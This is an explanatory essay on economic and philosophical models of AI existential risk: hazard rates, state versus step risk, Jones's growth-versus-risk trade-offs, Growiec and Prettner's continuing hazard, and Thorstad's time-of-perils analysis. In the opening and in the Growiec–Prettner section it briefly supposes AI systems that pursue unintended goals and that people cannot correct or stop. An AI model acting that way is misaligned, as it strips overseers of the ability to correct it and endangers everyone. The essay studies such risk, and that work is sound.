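# AI catastrophe as a single gamble or a continuing hazard: how the choice of model changes the case for slower development

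## Absorbing states, hazard rates and two ways of counting risk

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. This definition comes from *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), an economics paper on whether faster technological progress makes such an event more likely. In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), the usual candidate is a loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals that nobody intended and people can no longer correct or stop them. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models how a regulator might pace a leading AI laboratory when the catastrophe is an irreversible loss of control.

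Economists and philosophers describe the danger of AI catastrophe in two ways. Some treat it as a single gamble in which a company launches a superintelligent system (one far more capable than people at nearly every mental task) and the launch either goes well or doesn't. Others treat it as a continuing hazard, with risk that accumulates month after month. Which view people hold strongly influences whether they want AI development to slow down. If all the danger comes from the launch, delaying it by a year doesn't by itself change the odds. If the danger lasts for as long as a risky system exists, a year's delay during that period adds a year of exposure. Delay can lower the risk, but only if something useful happens in the meantime.

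### Why one kind of accident is different

In probability theory, an absorbing state is one that a process can enter but never leave. Extinction is the clearest example. A permanent loss of human control would be another, even if everybody stayed alive. If people could regain control after fifty years, the loss would be terrible, but it would not be an absorbing state.

After a recoverable accident, such as a chemical spill or a banking crisis, the survivors pay for the damage, investigate, and change the rules using what they learned. An absorbing catastrophe leaves nobody able to do this, so societies cannot learn to avoid one by trial and error. They also have no track record to learn from, because any society that still exists will have had no existential catastrophes.

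An absorbing state also changes how expected losses are counted. Suppose an accident has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and costs a tenth of a year's income. Over a century, a society should expect about one such accident and lose about a tenth of a year's income. If an event that ends everything has the same 1 percent annual chance, the society can expect only about 63 of the next hundred years, because each year counts only if the catastrophe has not already happened. These figures are made up, but they show why a planner who faces an absorbing state multiplies each future benefit by the probability that anyone is there to receive it.

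### Hazard and survival

The hazard rate, written λ (lambda), is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Let S(t) be the probability of reaching time t unharmed. In each short stretch of time dt, a fraction λ dt of that probability disappears, so

dS/dt = −λS, with S(0) = 1.

The solution is S(t) = e^(−H), where S(t) is the probability that the catastrophe has not happened by time t and H is the cumulative hazard, the hazard rate added up from the start until t. The probability that it has happened by then is 1 − e^(−H). In Gan's example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent. The probability is below 12 percent because the catastrophe can happen only once, so each month's hazard applies only if the world has survived the earlier months.

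The hazard and the probability are nearly equal at small values, so they are easy to confuse. At large values they differ, and a hazard rate can exceed one. In Gan's main scenario, a laboratory developing AI at full speed faces a hazard of 1.20 a month at the very end. One month at that rate would carry a catastrophe risk of about 70 percent. Halving H also does not halve the risk. A 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to an H of about 1.39, and halving that H reduces the chance only to 50 percent.

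A hazard of 1 percent a year for a century gives a cumulative hazard of H = 1 and a catastrophe probability of about 63 percent. A single gamble with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, followed by complete safety, has a cumulative hazard of about 0.105, which the yearly hazard reaches in ten and a half years. The two risks are therefore about equally bad over a decade, but the yearly hazard is far worse over a century.

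Cumulative hazard, H, determines a society's chance of surviving a period, but not how many good years it can expect during that period. Two paths with the same H over a century offer the same chance of reaching its end, but people can expect many more good years on the path where the danger falls mostly in the last decade.

The method comes from environmental economics. Gan traces it to models in which the probability of a catastrophe depends on a stock that a planner controls, and cites Cropper (1976), Clarke and Reed (1994), and Tsur and Zemel (1996). For example, emissions add to a stock of pollution, which raises the chance of ecological collapse, so the planner has to weigh present consumption against a collapse that may come at any time. In the AI models, the level of technology takes the place of pollution. The analogy is imperfect because pollution may disperse if people stop emitting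 it, whereas knowledge of how to build a dangerous system mostly remains.

### When survival can last

The probability of surviving forever is positive only if the cumulative hazard H stays finite, because e^(−H) goes to zero as H grows without limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner build their whole analysis on this condition. Even if the hazard rate falls towards zero, the cumulative hazard can still grow without limit and make catastrophe certain.

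Three made-up hazards, each starting at 1 percent a year, show the difference. The first stays constant. The second falls as 1/(100 + t), where t is the number of years from now. The third falls exponentially, losing about 2 percent of its value each year. The table gives the probability of survival under each.

| Years from now | Constant | Falling as 1/(100 + t) | Falling exponentially |
|---|---|---|---|
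| 100 | 37% | 50% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 9% | 61% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 1% | 61% |
| For ever | 0 | 0 | 61% |

After a thousand years the hazard in the middle column is below a tenth of a percent a year and still shrinking, but its sum grows like a logarithm, with no upper limit. The exponential hazard adds up to 0.5 over all of time, and most of that comes in the first century, so a society that survives the early years faces little further risk. A slower decline than the exponential can also give a finite sum. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner note, a hazard that falls as a power of time has a finite sum whenever the power is greater than one, and 1/t is the borderline case, where the sum is infinite.

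"For ever" needs a qualification, because their paper covers only man-made catastrophes. They set natural ones aside because Snyder-Beattie and colleagues (2019) estimated the natural hazard to humanity at below one in 870,000 a year. The condition alone also doesn't show how urgent the danger is. A constant hazard of one in a million a year makes catastrophe certain in the end, but the average wait is a million years. People who think the present hazard is high can hope for a long future only if they also think the danger is temporary, a view known as the "time of perils" hypothesis.

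### State risks, step risks and the single gamble

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition, and it builds up for as long as the condition lasts. A step risk comes from moving to a new condition. Toby Ord calls step risk "transition risk" in *The Precipice* (2020), and many later authors follow him. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, uses asteroids as an example of state risk, since without any effort to deflect them, a collision by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029. According to the entry, the total risk from a step does not generally depend on how long the transition takes, so there is no presumption for or against delay.

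The same entry also infers that most existential risk comes from transitions, because natural risks tend to be state risks, man-made risks tend to be step risks, and man-made risks are the much larger group. This seems too quick, because man-made risks can also accumulate over time. Nuclear arsenals are man-made, and the cumulative risk from them increases with every year they stand ready for use.

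AI plausibly carries both kinds. Gan puts the state hazard in the operation of an existing model, which has more chances to act against its developers' intentions the longer it is in use. The step hazard lies in training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. His scenario gives each source half of the full-speed danger, but that split is an assumption and rests on no measurement. Bostrom had a view on a related comparison. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a post from an online reading group on his book, he judged the state risks of waiting in a world without advanced AI to be low relative to the step risk of AI itself, and this was a large part of why he thought fast progress in computer hardware undesirable. (The danger from everything other than AI, which continues while people wait, is the background hazard.)

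One-shot risk is the extreme case of step risk, with all the danger in a single step. λ is zero at every moment except one, when H jumps by −ln(1 − p), where p is the probability that the step ends in catastrophe. For p = 10 percent, the jump is the 0.105 of the earlier example. The same formula therefore covers both the single gamble and the continuing hazard, which differ only in how the hazard is spread over time. Many cases fall between the two. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the full-speed danger falls in the last three months of an eighteen-month period, which is much closer to a single moment than to a steady yearly risk.

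A pure one-shot model also assumes that nothing bad ever happens if nobody takes the step. In the 2025 revision of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner criticize a growing literature for studying the trade-off in settings where stagnation is perfectly safe. Once any risky technology exists, stagnation is hazardous too.

### How speed enters the sum

To see what slower progress does to total risk, let A be the level of technology and Ȧ the speed at which it advances. Let h(A) be the state hazard, in units of risk per month spent at level A, and k(A) the step hazard, in units of risk per unit of technology gained. The hazard per month is then

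λ = h(A) + k(A)Ȧ.

The speed multiplies k because a society that advances twice as fast takes twice as many steps in a month. Cumulative hazard is the sum of λ over time. But as long as technology keeps advancing, each level is crossed exactly once, and one can add up the danger level by level instead of month by month. Crossing a small stretch dA takes a time dt = dA/Ȧ. Putting this into the sum gives

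H = ∫ h(A)/Ȧ dA + ∫ k(A) dA.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use this change of variable for state risk, and Gan writes out both terms. Speed is in the denominator of the state term, so halving it doubles the contribution of every level. Speed cancels out of the step term, so moving faster or slower changes when the step risk arrives but not its total. Gan compares the two terms to the dangers of a climb, where there is one risk for each day spent high on the mountain and another for each stretch climbed.

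Suppose, for illustration, that technology has to rise from 0 to 1, the state hazard stays at 0.01 a month, and the step hazard adds up to 0.2 over that range.

| Path | Months | State term | Step term | H | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double speed | 10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 26% |
| Normal speed | 20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 33% |
| Normal speed with a 12-month pause | 32 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 41% |
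| Half speed | 40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 45% |

The pause needs separate treatment because Ȧ is zero while it lasts, and we cannot divide by it. It adds its length times the state hazard at the level of A where it occurs. When h varies with A, the level at which a pause occurs matters, because twelve months with a weak and fairly harmless system adds much less risk than twelve months with a dangerous one.

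These totals compare the paths at the same level of technology, not on the same date. At month 20 the half-speed society has accumulated an H of 0.30, against 0.40 for the society at normal speed, so up to that date it has been safer. But it still has half the range to cross, while the normal-speed society has crossed all of it. Much of the disagreement about slowing down may arise because some people care about the next twenty months and others about the whole crossing, which can lead them to opposite conclusions even if they accept the same hazards.

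The same point explains a surprising result of Trammell and Aschenbrenner. Suppose that all risk is state risk and that technology is advancing into more dangerous states. Acceleration then raises the hazard rate immediately, but it lowers the cumulative hazard, provided the cumulative hazard was finite, because it shortens the time spent at each level of technology. If it was infinite, catastrophe was certain anyway, so a temporary acceleration makes no difference.

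The total hazard, H, also depends on what happens at the top of the range. Gan's baseline assumes that the danger ends once AI outperforms the best human experts at virtually all mental tasks. If a state hazard continued for ever at that level, H would be infinite on every row of the table. Stagnation, a permanent stop part of the way up, has the same problem. In the example, stopping halfway avoids half of the step hazard but leaves a state hazard of 0.01 a month that never ends. A permanent stop protects a society only if the level at which it stops is safe, or if its state hazard keeps falling quickly enough for some other reason.

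Taken at face value, the identity doesn't support slowing down on the way to a fixed level of technology, because slowing down increases the state term and leaves the step term unchanged. But this result assumes that h and k at each level of technology don't depend on the date or on how much protective research people have done by then. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves show that the result can reverse without this assumption. Suppose the hazard rate is A(1 + t)^(−2), where A is the level of technology, so that more advanced technology is always more dangerous but protection improves over time whatever the level of A. Suppose also that A grows as (1 + t)^m. With m = 0.5, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of lasting survival is about 14 percent. With m = 1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance is zero, because dangerous levels of technology arrive before the protection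 does. Safety research that accumulates during a slowdown can also make slower development safer.

The identity also requires k to be independent of speed, so ten risky experiments must carry the same total danger whether laboratories run them all at once or one after another.

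## How much risk faster growth can justify: Jones's gamble, and a hazard that continues

Adding up the hazard shows how dangerous a path is, but not whether the danger is worth accepting. Economists usually decide that by weighing the danger against faster growth. Charles Jones of Stanford has worked on this question since at least 2010. In *Life and Growth* (2016), he argued that because some technologies save lives and others threaten them, a society may do best to grow much more slowly than it could.

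### Growth as Russian roulette

The 2013 version of *Life and Growth* contains the simplest form of the argument. One person is alive in each period and has one decision to make, whether to do research. With probability 1 − π the research succeeds and raises consumption c by a fraction g. With a small probability π it causes a disaster that kills the person. Without research, consumption stays the same and nobody dies. Jones sets the utility (welfare) of being dead at zero, so research is worthwhile if

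(1 − π) u(c(1 + g)) > u(c),

where u(c) is the utility of living with consumption c. For small steps this is roughly the same as

g > π/(1 − π) × v(c), with v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)c).

The ratio v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Dividing u by the marginal utility u′ converts the value of being alive into an amount of goods, and dividing by c expresses that amount as a multiple of what the person consumes in a year.

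The decision then depends on how v changes as people get richer. Jones uses a standard utility function,

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1.

The curvature γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, ū. If γ is below 1 and ū is zero, v is constant, so a society that accepts the first gamble goes on gambling for ever. If γ is 1 or more, v rises with wealth, and at some point another small risk of death outweighs the benefit of another rise in consumption.

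Jones's 2010 draft considers a version of the model in which faster growth brings a higher death rate, and the disaster can be read as killing either one person or everybody. If the risk is existential, a society with γ below 1 grows until the catastrophe comes. Its cumulative hazard is infinite, so the catastrophe comes with probability one. A society with γ of 1 or more eventually stops growing, which keeps its cumulative hazard finite, and it survives for ever if the catastrophe has not happened by then.

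The Russian roulette model leaves out life-saving research. When Jones adds it to the 2013 version, concern for safety can slow consumption growth, for example from 4 percent a year to 1 percent, but never stops it.

### Running a dangerous AI for T years

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, applied the same reasoning to AI. A planner, an imaginary decision-maker who wants the greatest total welfare, can run an advanced AI for T years. While it runs, consumption grows at rate g and humanity faces a constant hazard rate δ. When the planner switches it off, both the growth and the danger stop. Humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), and the survivors consume c₀e^(gT), where c₀ is consumption today. The planner chooses T to maximize

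e^(−δT) u(c₀e^(gT)).

In Jones's model, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and the survivors then consume the same amount forever. Population size and the discount rate (how much less the planner values later welfare) only scale the whole expression, so they don't affect the choice of T.

To find the best T, take the logarithm and set its derivative to zero. This gives −δ + g u′(c)c/u(c) = 0, or

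u(c)/(u′(c)c) = g/δ.

The left side is v, the value of a year of life. The right side is the growth gained per unit of risk. If AI adds 10 percent growth for a 1 percent risk, the ratio is 10, and the planner keeps the AI running until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. At that point, the expected loss from a 1 percent chance of losing everything equals the benefit of 10 percent more consumption.

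Jones starts from American figures. A year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000, so v is about 6. He chose 10 percent growth to be generous to AI, and he describes his risk figures as completely made up. With a hazard of 1 percent a year, he gets these results:

| Curvature γ | Years of running | Consumption multiplied by | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
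| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

In all three cases the planner stops when v reaches 10, but consumption has to grow by different amounts to get there. With logarithmic utility, v rises with the logarithm of consumption, so raising it by 4 takes a 55-fold increase in consumption (e⁴ is about 55). With γ = 2 and today's consumption set to 1, v equals 7c − 1, so consumption has to rise only 57 percent.

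If the hazard is 2 percent a year instead, the ratio g/δ is 5. Since v is already 6, which is higher, the planner never switches the AI on, whatever the curvature of utility. With logarithmic utility, a difference of one percentage point in the annual hazard, which nobody knows, therefore determines whether the planner accepts a one-in-three risk of extinction or refuses to use the AI at all.

Jones also points out that poor people should be more willing to gamble than rich people. With γ = 2, his formula gives a v of 2.5 for someone who consumes half the American average, and that person would start the AI at any hazard up to 4 percent a year. Someone who consumes twice the average has a v of 13 and would refuse any hazard above about 0.8 percent. They cannot each choose their own level of risk, because extinction would kill them both.

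The rule fixes how far to go, but not how fast. The level of consumption at which the planner stops depends only on the ratio g/δ, and the cumulative hazard on the way there is

H = δT = (δ/g) log(c/c₀).

Suppose both g and δ double, to 20 percent and 2 percent. With logarithmic utility, the planner runs the AI for 20 years instead of 40, but consumption still rises 55-fold and the total risk is still 33 percent. As with a step risk, each proportional rise in consumption carries the same danger however fast it happens.

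The result changes if growth doubles while the hazard stays at 1 percent a year. People then reach the 55-fold increase with a total risk of only 18 percent. But the planner doesn't stop there, because the ratio is now 20. The AI runs for 70 years, and the total risk comes to 50 percent. A better bargain leads the planner to take more risk overall. (Neither doubling is among Jones's own cases, but both follow from his formula.)

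### One launch and permanent growth

In Jones's second model the planner decides only once. Launching the AI kills everybody immediately with probability p. If it doesn't, growth is faster for ever and nobody faces any further existential risk, which makes this a pure one-shot gamble. The planner launches if p is below a cut-off,

p* = 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI),

where U is the discounted welfare of everyone who will live. Without AI, consumption grows at 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. A successful launch brings either 10 percent growth or a "singularity", which here means infinite consumption at once. It may also halve the death rate. Jones calculates the highest acceptable risk in each case:

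| Curvature γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Singularity | Singularity, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

The row for γ = 2 shows why infinite consumption adds so little. In units where today's consumption is 1, the ceiling on utility is 7, and Jones's discounting makes a future spent permanently at that ceiling worth 350. Ordinary growth of 2 percent already gives 325, and growth of 10 percent gives about 342. Without AI, people can therefore expect 93 percent of all the welfare that consumption could provide, which leaves little to gain from the gamble. When γ is 1 or below, utility has no ceiling, and the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for a singularity, a result Jones finds unappealing.

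Longer lives change the answer because they don't run into diminishing returns. Jones explains that lower mortality and existential risk are measured in the same units. A person can die of cancer or in an AI catastrophe, and in his model only the total chance of dying matters.

But part of this effect comes from how the model counts people. The birth rate is fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and the planner adds up everyone's welfare. When Jones makes the planner more patient, the cut-off for a singularity with γ = 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if mortality stays the same, but rises from 30 to 91 percent if mortality halves, because the growing population makes the future with AI almost infinitely valuable. Jones replies with an example in which the number of births is constant and people live twice as long. The planner then accepts a risk of up to 50 percent,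 which is still enormous, but this figure also depends on valuing a population twice the size.

harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this dependence directly. If AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year, the acceptable risk is 52 percent when the planner simply adds people up. It is 36 percent when welfare rises with the logarithm of population, and 8 percent with a more cautious function. The post also asks what happens to a society that applies such cut-offs at several turning points. Five gambles at 29 percent each would leave it an 18 percent chance of surviving them all. A cut-off for one launch is therefore a poor guide for an industry that launches a stronger system every few months, unless only one of those launches is dangerous.

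### Buying safety with time or money

The danger is fixed in both of Jones's models, but he acknowledges that it may be best to wait until nobody can reduce the risk any further, and only then apply his rule. Houlden added this possibility to the first model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*. He spread the risk over time and allowed 2 percent growth when the AI is off. With nearly logarithmic utility, 10 percent growth under AI and a 1 percent hazard, allowing this 2 percent growth is enough to cut the best running time from 37 years to 15, because switching the AI off no longer means giving up growth altogether.

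Houlden then tried a six-month pause before an AI that brings 30 percent growth, assuming the pause would lower the later hazard from 1 percent a year to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause raised welfare only when curvature was low, and then only if the planner was patient or the hazard fell by the larger amount. The best case improved the discounted value of the future by 3.27 percent, while an unhelpful pause could reduce it by around 0.4 percent. The less cautious planner gains more from a pause, probably because this planner intends to run the AI for decades. Over that time, even a slightly lower annual hazard prevents a lot of danger, much more than it would for a planner who will switch the AI off after a few years.

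Houlden let the planner choose how long to pause, and assumed that each year of waiting cuts the hazard by about 10 percent. A five-year pause then lowers the hazard from 1 to 0.6 percent, and a thirteen-year pause lowers it to 0.27 percent. The post originally found no pause worthwhile at higher curvature, but that finding is unreliable. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in this part of the code, and said that the corrected code shows more cases in which a pause is best. He also doubts that waiting alone makes AI safer, and suggests that a better model would include spending on safety research.

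Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, studied spending, though not the timing of AI. People know that AI is coming and that a single existential risk will arrive at the end of a period of T years, with T usually set at 10. In the meantime they can spend a share s of income to reduce it. The best share satisfies

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of remaining life.

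Effectiveness here is the percentage fall in risk from 1 percent more spending. Jones first uses deliberately low numbers. With an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1 percent and a remaining life worth 180 years of consumption, the right side is 1.8 percent. In his full baseline, the risk is 1 percent, spending can remove half of it, and the best share to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP every year. This counts only the welfare of people already alive.

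Jones has no good evidence on how well safety spending works, so he also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. In slides from August 2025, he reports an average best share of 8.1 percent. But in a third of the simulations the best share was zero, because the risk was small or money could do little to reduce it.

In this model, the hazard is zero until the last moment of the period, so a longer period adds no danger and gives people more years to pay for protection. If that described AI well, a delay with serious safety spending would look attractive. Jones's slides list slowing down and investing in safety research as one possible strategy, but his model doesn't let anyone choose when the hazard arrives.

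### A hazard that outlasts the launch

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) drops the assumption that survivors of the launch are safe. "p(doom)" is an informal name for the probability of an AI catastrophe. The model begins when an AI that outperforms people at all economically valuable work takes over the main decisions. The AI's goals may conflict with human welfare from the start, even if it isn't hostile to people. Or it may begin with acceptable goals that nobody can correct later, when circumstances change or the side effects of very fast growth become dangerous. Pollution, new weapons and people's loss of control over their own lives could all build up in this way.

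In one version the hazard rate rises with the logarithm of consumption:

λ(t) = ε log C(t).

Here ε is the strength of the link between wealth and danger. If consumption starts at 1 and grows at rate g, then log C(t) = gt, so λ = εgt and the cumulative hazard is H = εgt²/2. The probability of surviving to time t is e^(−εgt²/2), and adding that up over all future years gives the expected survival time,

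√(π/(2εg)).

With εg = 0.0001, the hazard rises by a hundredth of a percentage point each year and reaches 1 percent a year after a century. Expected survival is about 125 years. Because the hazard never stops rising, catastrophe is eventually certain. Richer people could in principle buy protection, but the AI in this version has fixed goals and doesn't provide any.

Faster growth now lowers the total risk incurred in reaching a given level of consumption but shortens expected survival. With ε = 0.001, a thousandfold increase in consumption carries a total risk of 21 percent at 10 percent growth but only 11 percent at 20 percent growth, because people spend half as long at each level. Yet expected survival falls from 125 years to 89, because growth never stops and reaches the most dangerous levels sooner. Which path someone would prefer therefore depends on whether they expect growth to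 end at a safe plateau, which favors the faster path, or to continue without protection, which favors the slower one.

Growiec and Prettner use a discount rate of 3 percent a year to calculate how much risk a planner would tolerate in exchange for 30 percent growth instead of 1.75 percent. They think a curvature of 1.5 is realistic.

| Form of the danger | Tolerated with γ = 1 | Tolerated with γ = 1.5 |
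|---|---|---|
| One-off risk at takeover | up to 45% | up to 0.28% |
| Certain extinction at a later date | after 42 years or more | after 196 years or more |
| Hazard that rises to a ceiling | ceiling up to 1.7% a year | ceiling up to 0.009% a year |
| Hazard that rises without limit | ε up to 0.0009 | practically none |

The effect of patience also depends on the form of the danger. When Growiec and Prettner lower the discount rate from 3 to 0.2 percent with logarithmic utility, the one-off risk the planner accepts rises from 45 to 88 percent, but the minimum delay the planner requires before extinction also rises, from 42 to 267 years. A patient planner cares greatly about the distant future, which a successful one-off gamble makes much richer and delayed extinction is certain to destroy.

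### Why the two planners disagree

Jones's planner accepts a one-off risk of 4.9 percent with γ = 2. The planner in Growiec and Prettner's model, with the same γ and three times the growth, accepts a risk of about one in 87,000. A continuing hazard cannot explain this gap, because both figures are for a risk that ends immediately after the launch. Most of the gap comes from the different values of a year of life in the two models.

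Jones adjusts ū so that a year of life is worth six years of today's consumption, whatever the curvature of utility, γ. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at subsistence consumption, so the value of a year of life depends on γ. Their results imply that consumption starts at about 47,000 times subsistence, apparently because they measure annual consumption in dollars and set subsistence at one dollar a year. A year of life is then worth 11 years of consumption with γ = 1, about 430 with γ = 1.5 and about 47,000 with γ = 2.

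The last column below shows their one-off risk recalculated with a year of life worth 6, as in Jones, and with their growth and discount rates unchanged.

| Curvature γ | Implied value of a year of life | Risk tolerated by their planner | Risk tolerated if the value is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

With γ = 1.5, the same change moves the earliest date at which the planner would accept certain extinction from 196 years away to about 63. Greater curvature still makes the planner more cautious, but it doesn't by itself support Growiec and Prettner's conclusion that a realistic planner would want AI to be almost completely safe. That conclusion depends heavily on a value of life far above the one Jones uses.

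### Should curvature decide?

Economists estimate γ from ordinary behaviour, such as how people save and how they respond to financial risk. Nobody has observed choices about extinction or about consumption 55 times higher than today's, and Growiec and Prettner admit that they are in "uncharted territory". Their utility function uses one number for both how willingly people move consumption from one year to another and how willingly humanity gambles with its existence, though these could easily differ. They suggest a more general function that separates the two.

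The ceiling on utility is also questionable, because new products may raise it, according to an argument by the economist Philip Trammell that Houlden reports. Someone with unlimited wealth a thousand years ago could not have bought modern medicine, so even infinite consumption was worth less then. AI might invent goods that raise the ceiling again. In Jones's second model with γ = 2, raising the ceiling from 7 to 8 after a successful launch would increase the acceptable risk for a singularity from 7 percent to 19 percent.

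Other considerations favor more caution. Jones's planner treats the certain death of a tenth of the population and a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equally bad, since each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people think the second is much worse, and Jones accepts that this could justify lower cut-offs. Growiec and Prettner offer an evolutionary reason for the intuition. A population can recover from many separate deaths because the survivors can have children, but it cannot recover from extinction.

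No planner will make this choice. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to make it, people whose careers suggest an unusual tolerance for risk and who may feel that their rivals leave them no alternative. Jones similarly asks, beside the 33 percent gamble in the slides, whether entrepreneurs are simply not very risk averse. If so, a γ near 1 may fairly describe the people who decide, but that gives everyone else no reason to accept their gamble.

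## What surviving this century is worth if the danger returns

Economic models usually give little weight to welfare in the distant future. At the discount rate of 3 percent a year that Growiec and Prettner use, welfare a century from now counts for about a twentieth of welfare today. Many philosophers reject this kind of discounting. For them, most of what an existential catastrophe would destroy lies far in the future, and how much it would destroy depends on how long humanity could expect to last if it avoided that catastrophe.

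### Bostrom's ten million years

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live if humanity spread through the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. If ten billion people could live around each of its 10¹³ stars, every second of delay in settling it would lose more than ten trillion possible lives. For a utilitarian who wants as many good lives as possible, this looks like an argument for the fastest possible progress.

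Bostrom instead concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying colonization by more than ten million years. If survivors can expect a billion good years, raising the chance of getting them by one percentage point is worth 1 percent of a billion years, or ten million. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today can realistically hasten or delay colonization only by years or decades.

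That sum assumes that survivors will be almost perfectly safe afterwards. For them to expect a billion years, the hazard they face can be no more than about one in ten million per century. At ten times that hazard, their chance of lasting that long is only about 0.0045 percent, according to *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a post in the later debate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' upper bound for natural risk alone is more than a thousand times the one-in-ten-million limit, though a civilization spread across many stars would presumably face less natural danger.

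Bostrom's conclusion also depends on counting people who don't exist yet. If only present people matter, extinction would shorten their lives by about 40 years on average, which he considered comparable to the harm from poverty, hunger and disease. Faster progress might also let some of them live long enough to benefit from life-extending technology, so they must weigh speed against safety.

### A danger that never goes away

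The philosopher David Thorstad asked what survival is worth if the danger continues. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, started from a simple model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, and he later revised the paper as *High risk, low reward*. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and every century carries the same extinction risk, r. A century counts only if humanity gets through it, so the future is worth

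V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + …

Each term is the previous one multiplied by 1 − r. The sum of such a series is its first term divided by one minus the multiplier, which gives

V = v(1 − r)/r.

If the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent a century, the future is worth four centuries like this one, compared with 999 if the risk is 0.1 percent. The risk works like a discount rate, and 20 percent a century equals about 0.2 percent a year, the rate Growiec and Prettner give their patient planner.

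Now suppose people remove a fraction f of this century's risk but cannot change the risk in later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises from 1 − r to 1 − (1 − f)r, a gain of fr. Those who survive have had this century, worth v, and have a future worth v(1 − r)/r ahead of them. Together these come to v/r, so the cut adds

fr × v/r = fv.

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given proportion is the same whether the risk is 20 percent or 2 percent. When r is high, the cut is more likely to prevent a catastrophe, but the future it protects is shorter, and the two effects cancel. Removing a tenth of this century's risk adds 0.1v, or ten years' worth of human life as it is now, and removing all of it adds only v.

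Thorstad uses this result against people who think both that existential risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value. A high estimate weakens their case if they measure the reduction in percentage points. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point adds 0.01v/r, which is five centuries' worth of life at a risk of 0.2 percent but only five years at 20 percent.

These five years are far fewer than Bostrom's ten million, partly because Bostrom's percentage point refers to the risk over all of time. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, criticizes calculations that use cumulative risk instead of the risk in a particular period. If the risk is 20 percent in every century forever, catastrophe is eventually certain, and lowering the risk in this century alone doesn't change that.

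Thorstad then assumed that later centuries are worth more than earlier ones. If the Nth century from now is worth N times the present one, removing a tenth of a 20 percent risk adds 0.5v. If value grows with the square of N, it adds 4.5v, and with the cube, 60.5v. Cubic growth might describe a civilization that spreads through space in all directions. In each case the gain is far larger when the risk is low. With quadratic growth and a 0.2 percent risk, it is 49,950v.

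These growth models leave out a sudden jump in value. Bostrom considered simulated people, and his figures imply that the computing power around one star could support about 10²⁵ of them at once, more than a quadrillion times today's population. If that happened within a century or two and their lives counted as much as ours, even a short future would be enormously valuable. Thorstad's modest values therefore depend on both a persistent danger and the next few centuries being roughly comparable to this one.

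### A danger that ends

Under the time of perils hypothesis, the risk stays at r for N centuries and then falls to a much lower level, s. Once it has fallen, the future is worth V_safe = v(1 − s)/s. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk now adds

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) V_safe.

The part before the plus sign is the extra value during the dangerous centuries, which is always less than fv. The rest is the extra chance of surviving this century, multiplied by the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries and by the value of the safe future.

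If the risk is 20 percent per century for two centuries and 0.01 percent per century afterwards, V_safe is 9,999v. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 percent, then adds 0.1 × 0.36v = 0.036v during the dangerous period and 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 9,999v, or about 160v, after it. If the 20 percent risk lasted forever, the same cut would add only 0.1v, about 1/1,600 as much.

Thorstad's table gives the value of the same cut under other assumptions:

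| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

(In the text of both papers, he gives the later risk in the 160v example as 0.1 percent, but the table and the formula show that it should be 0.01 percent.)

The dangerous period therefore has to be short and the later risk very low. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces it every day for a year. The first person has a 64 percent chance of reaching Monday and should work hard to improve those odds. The second will almost certainly die within the year whatever happens today, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

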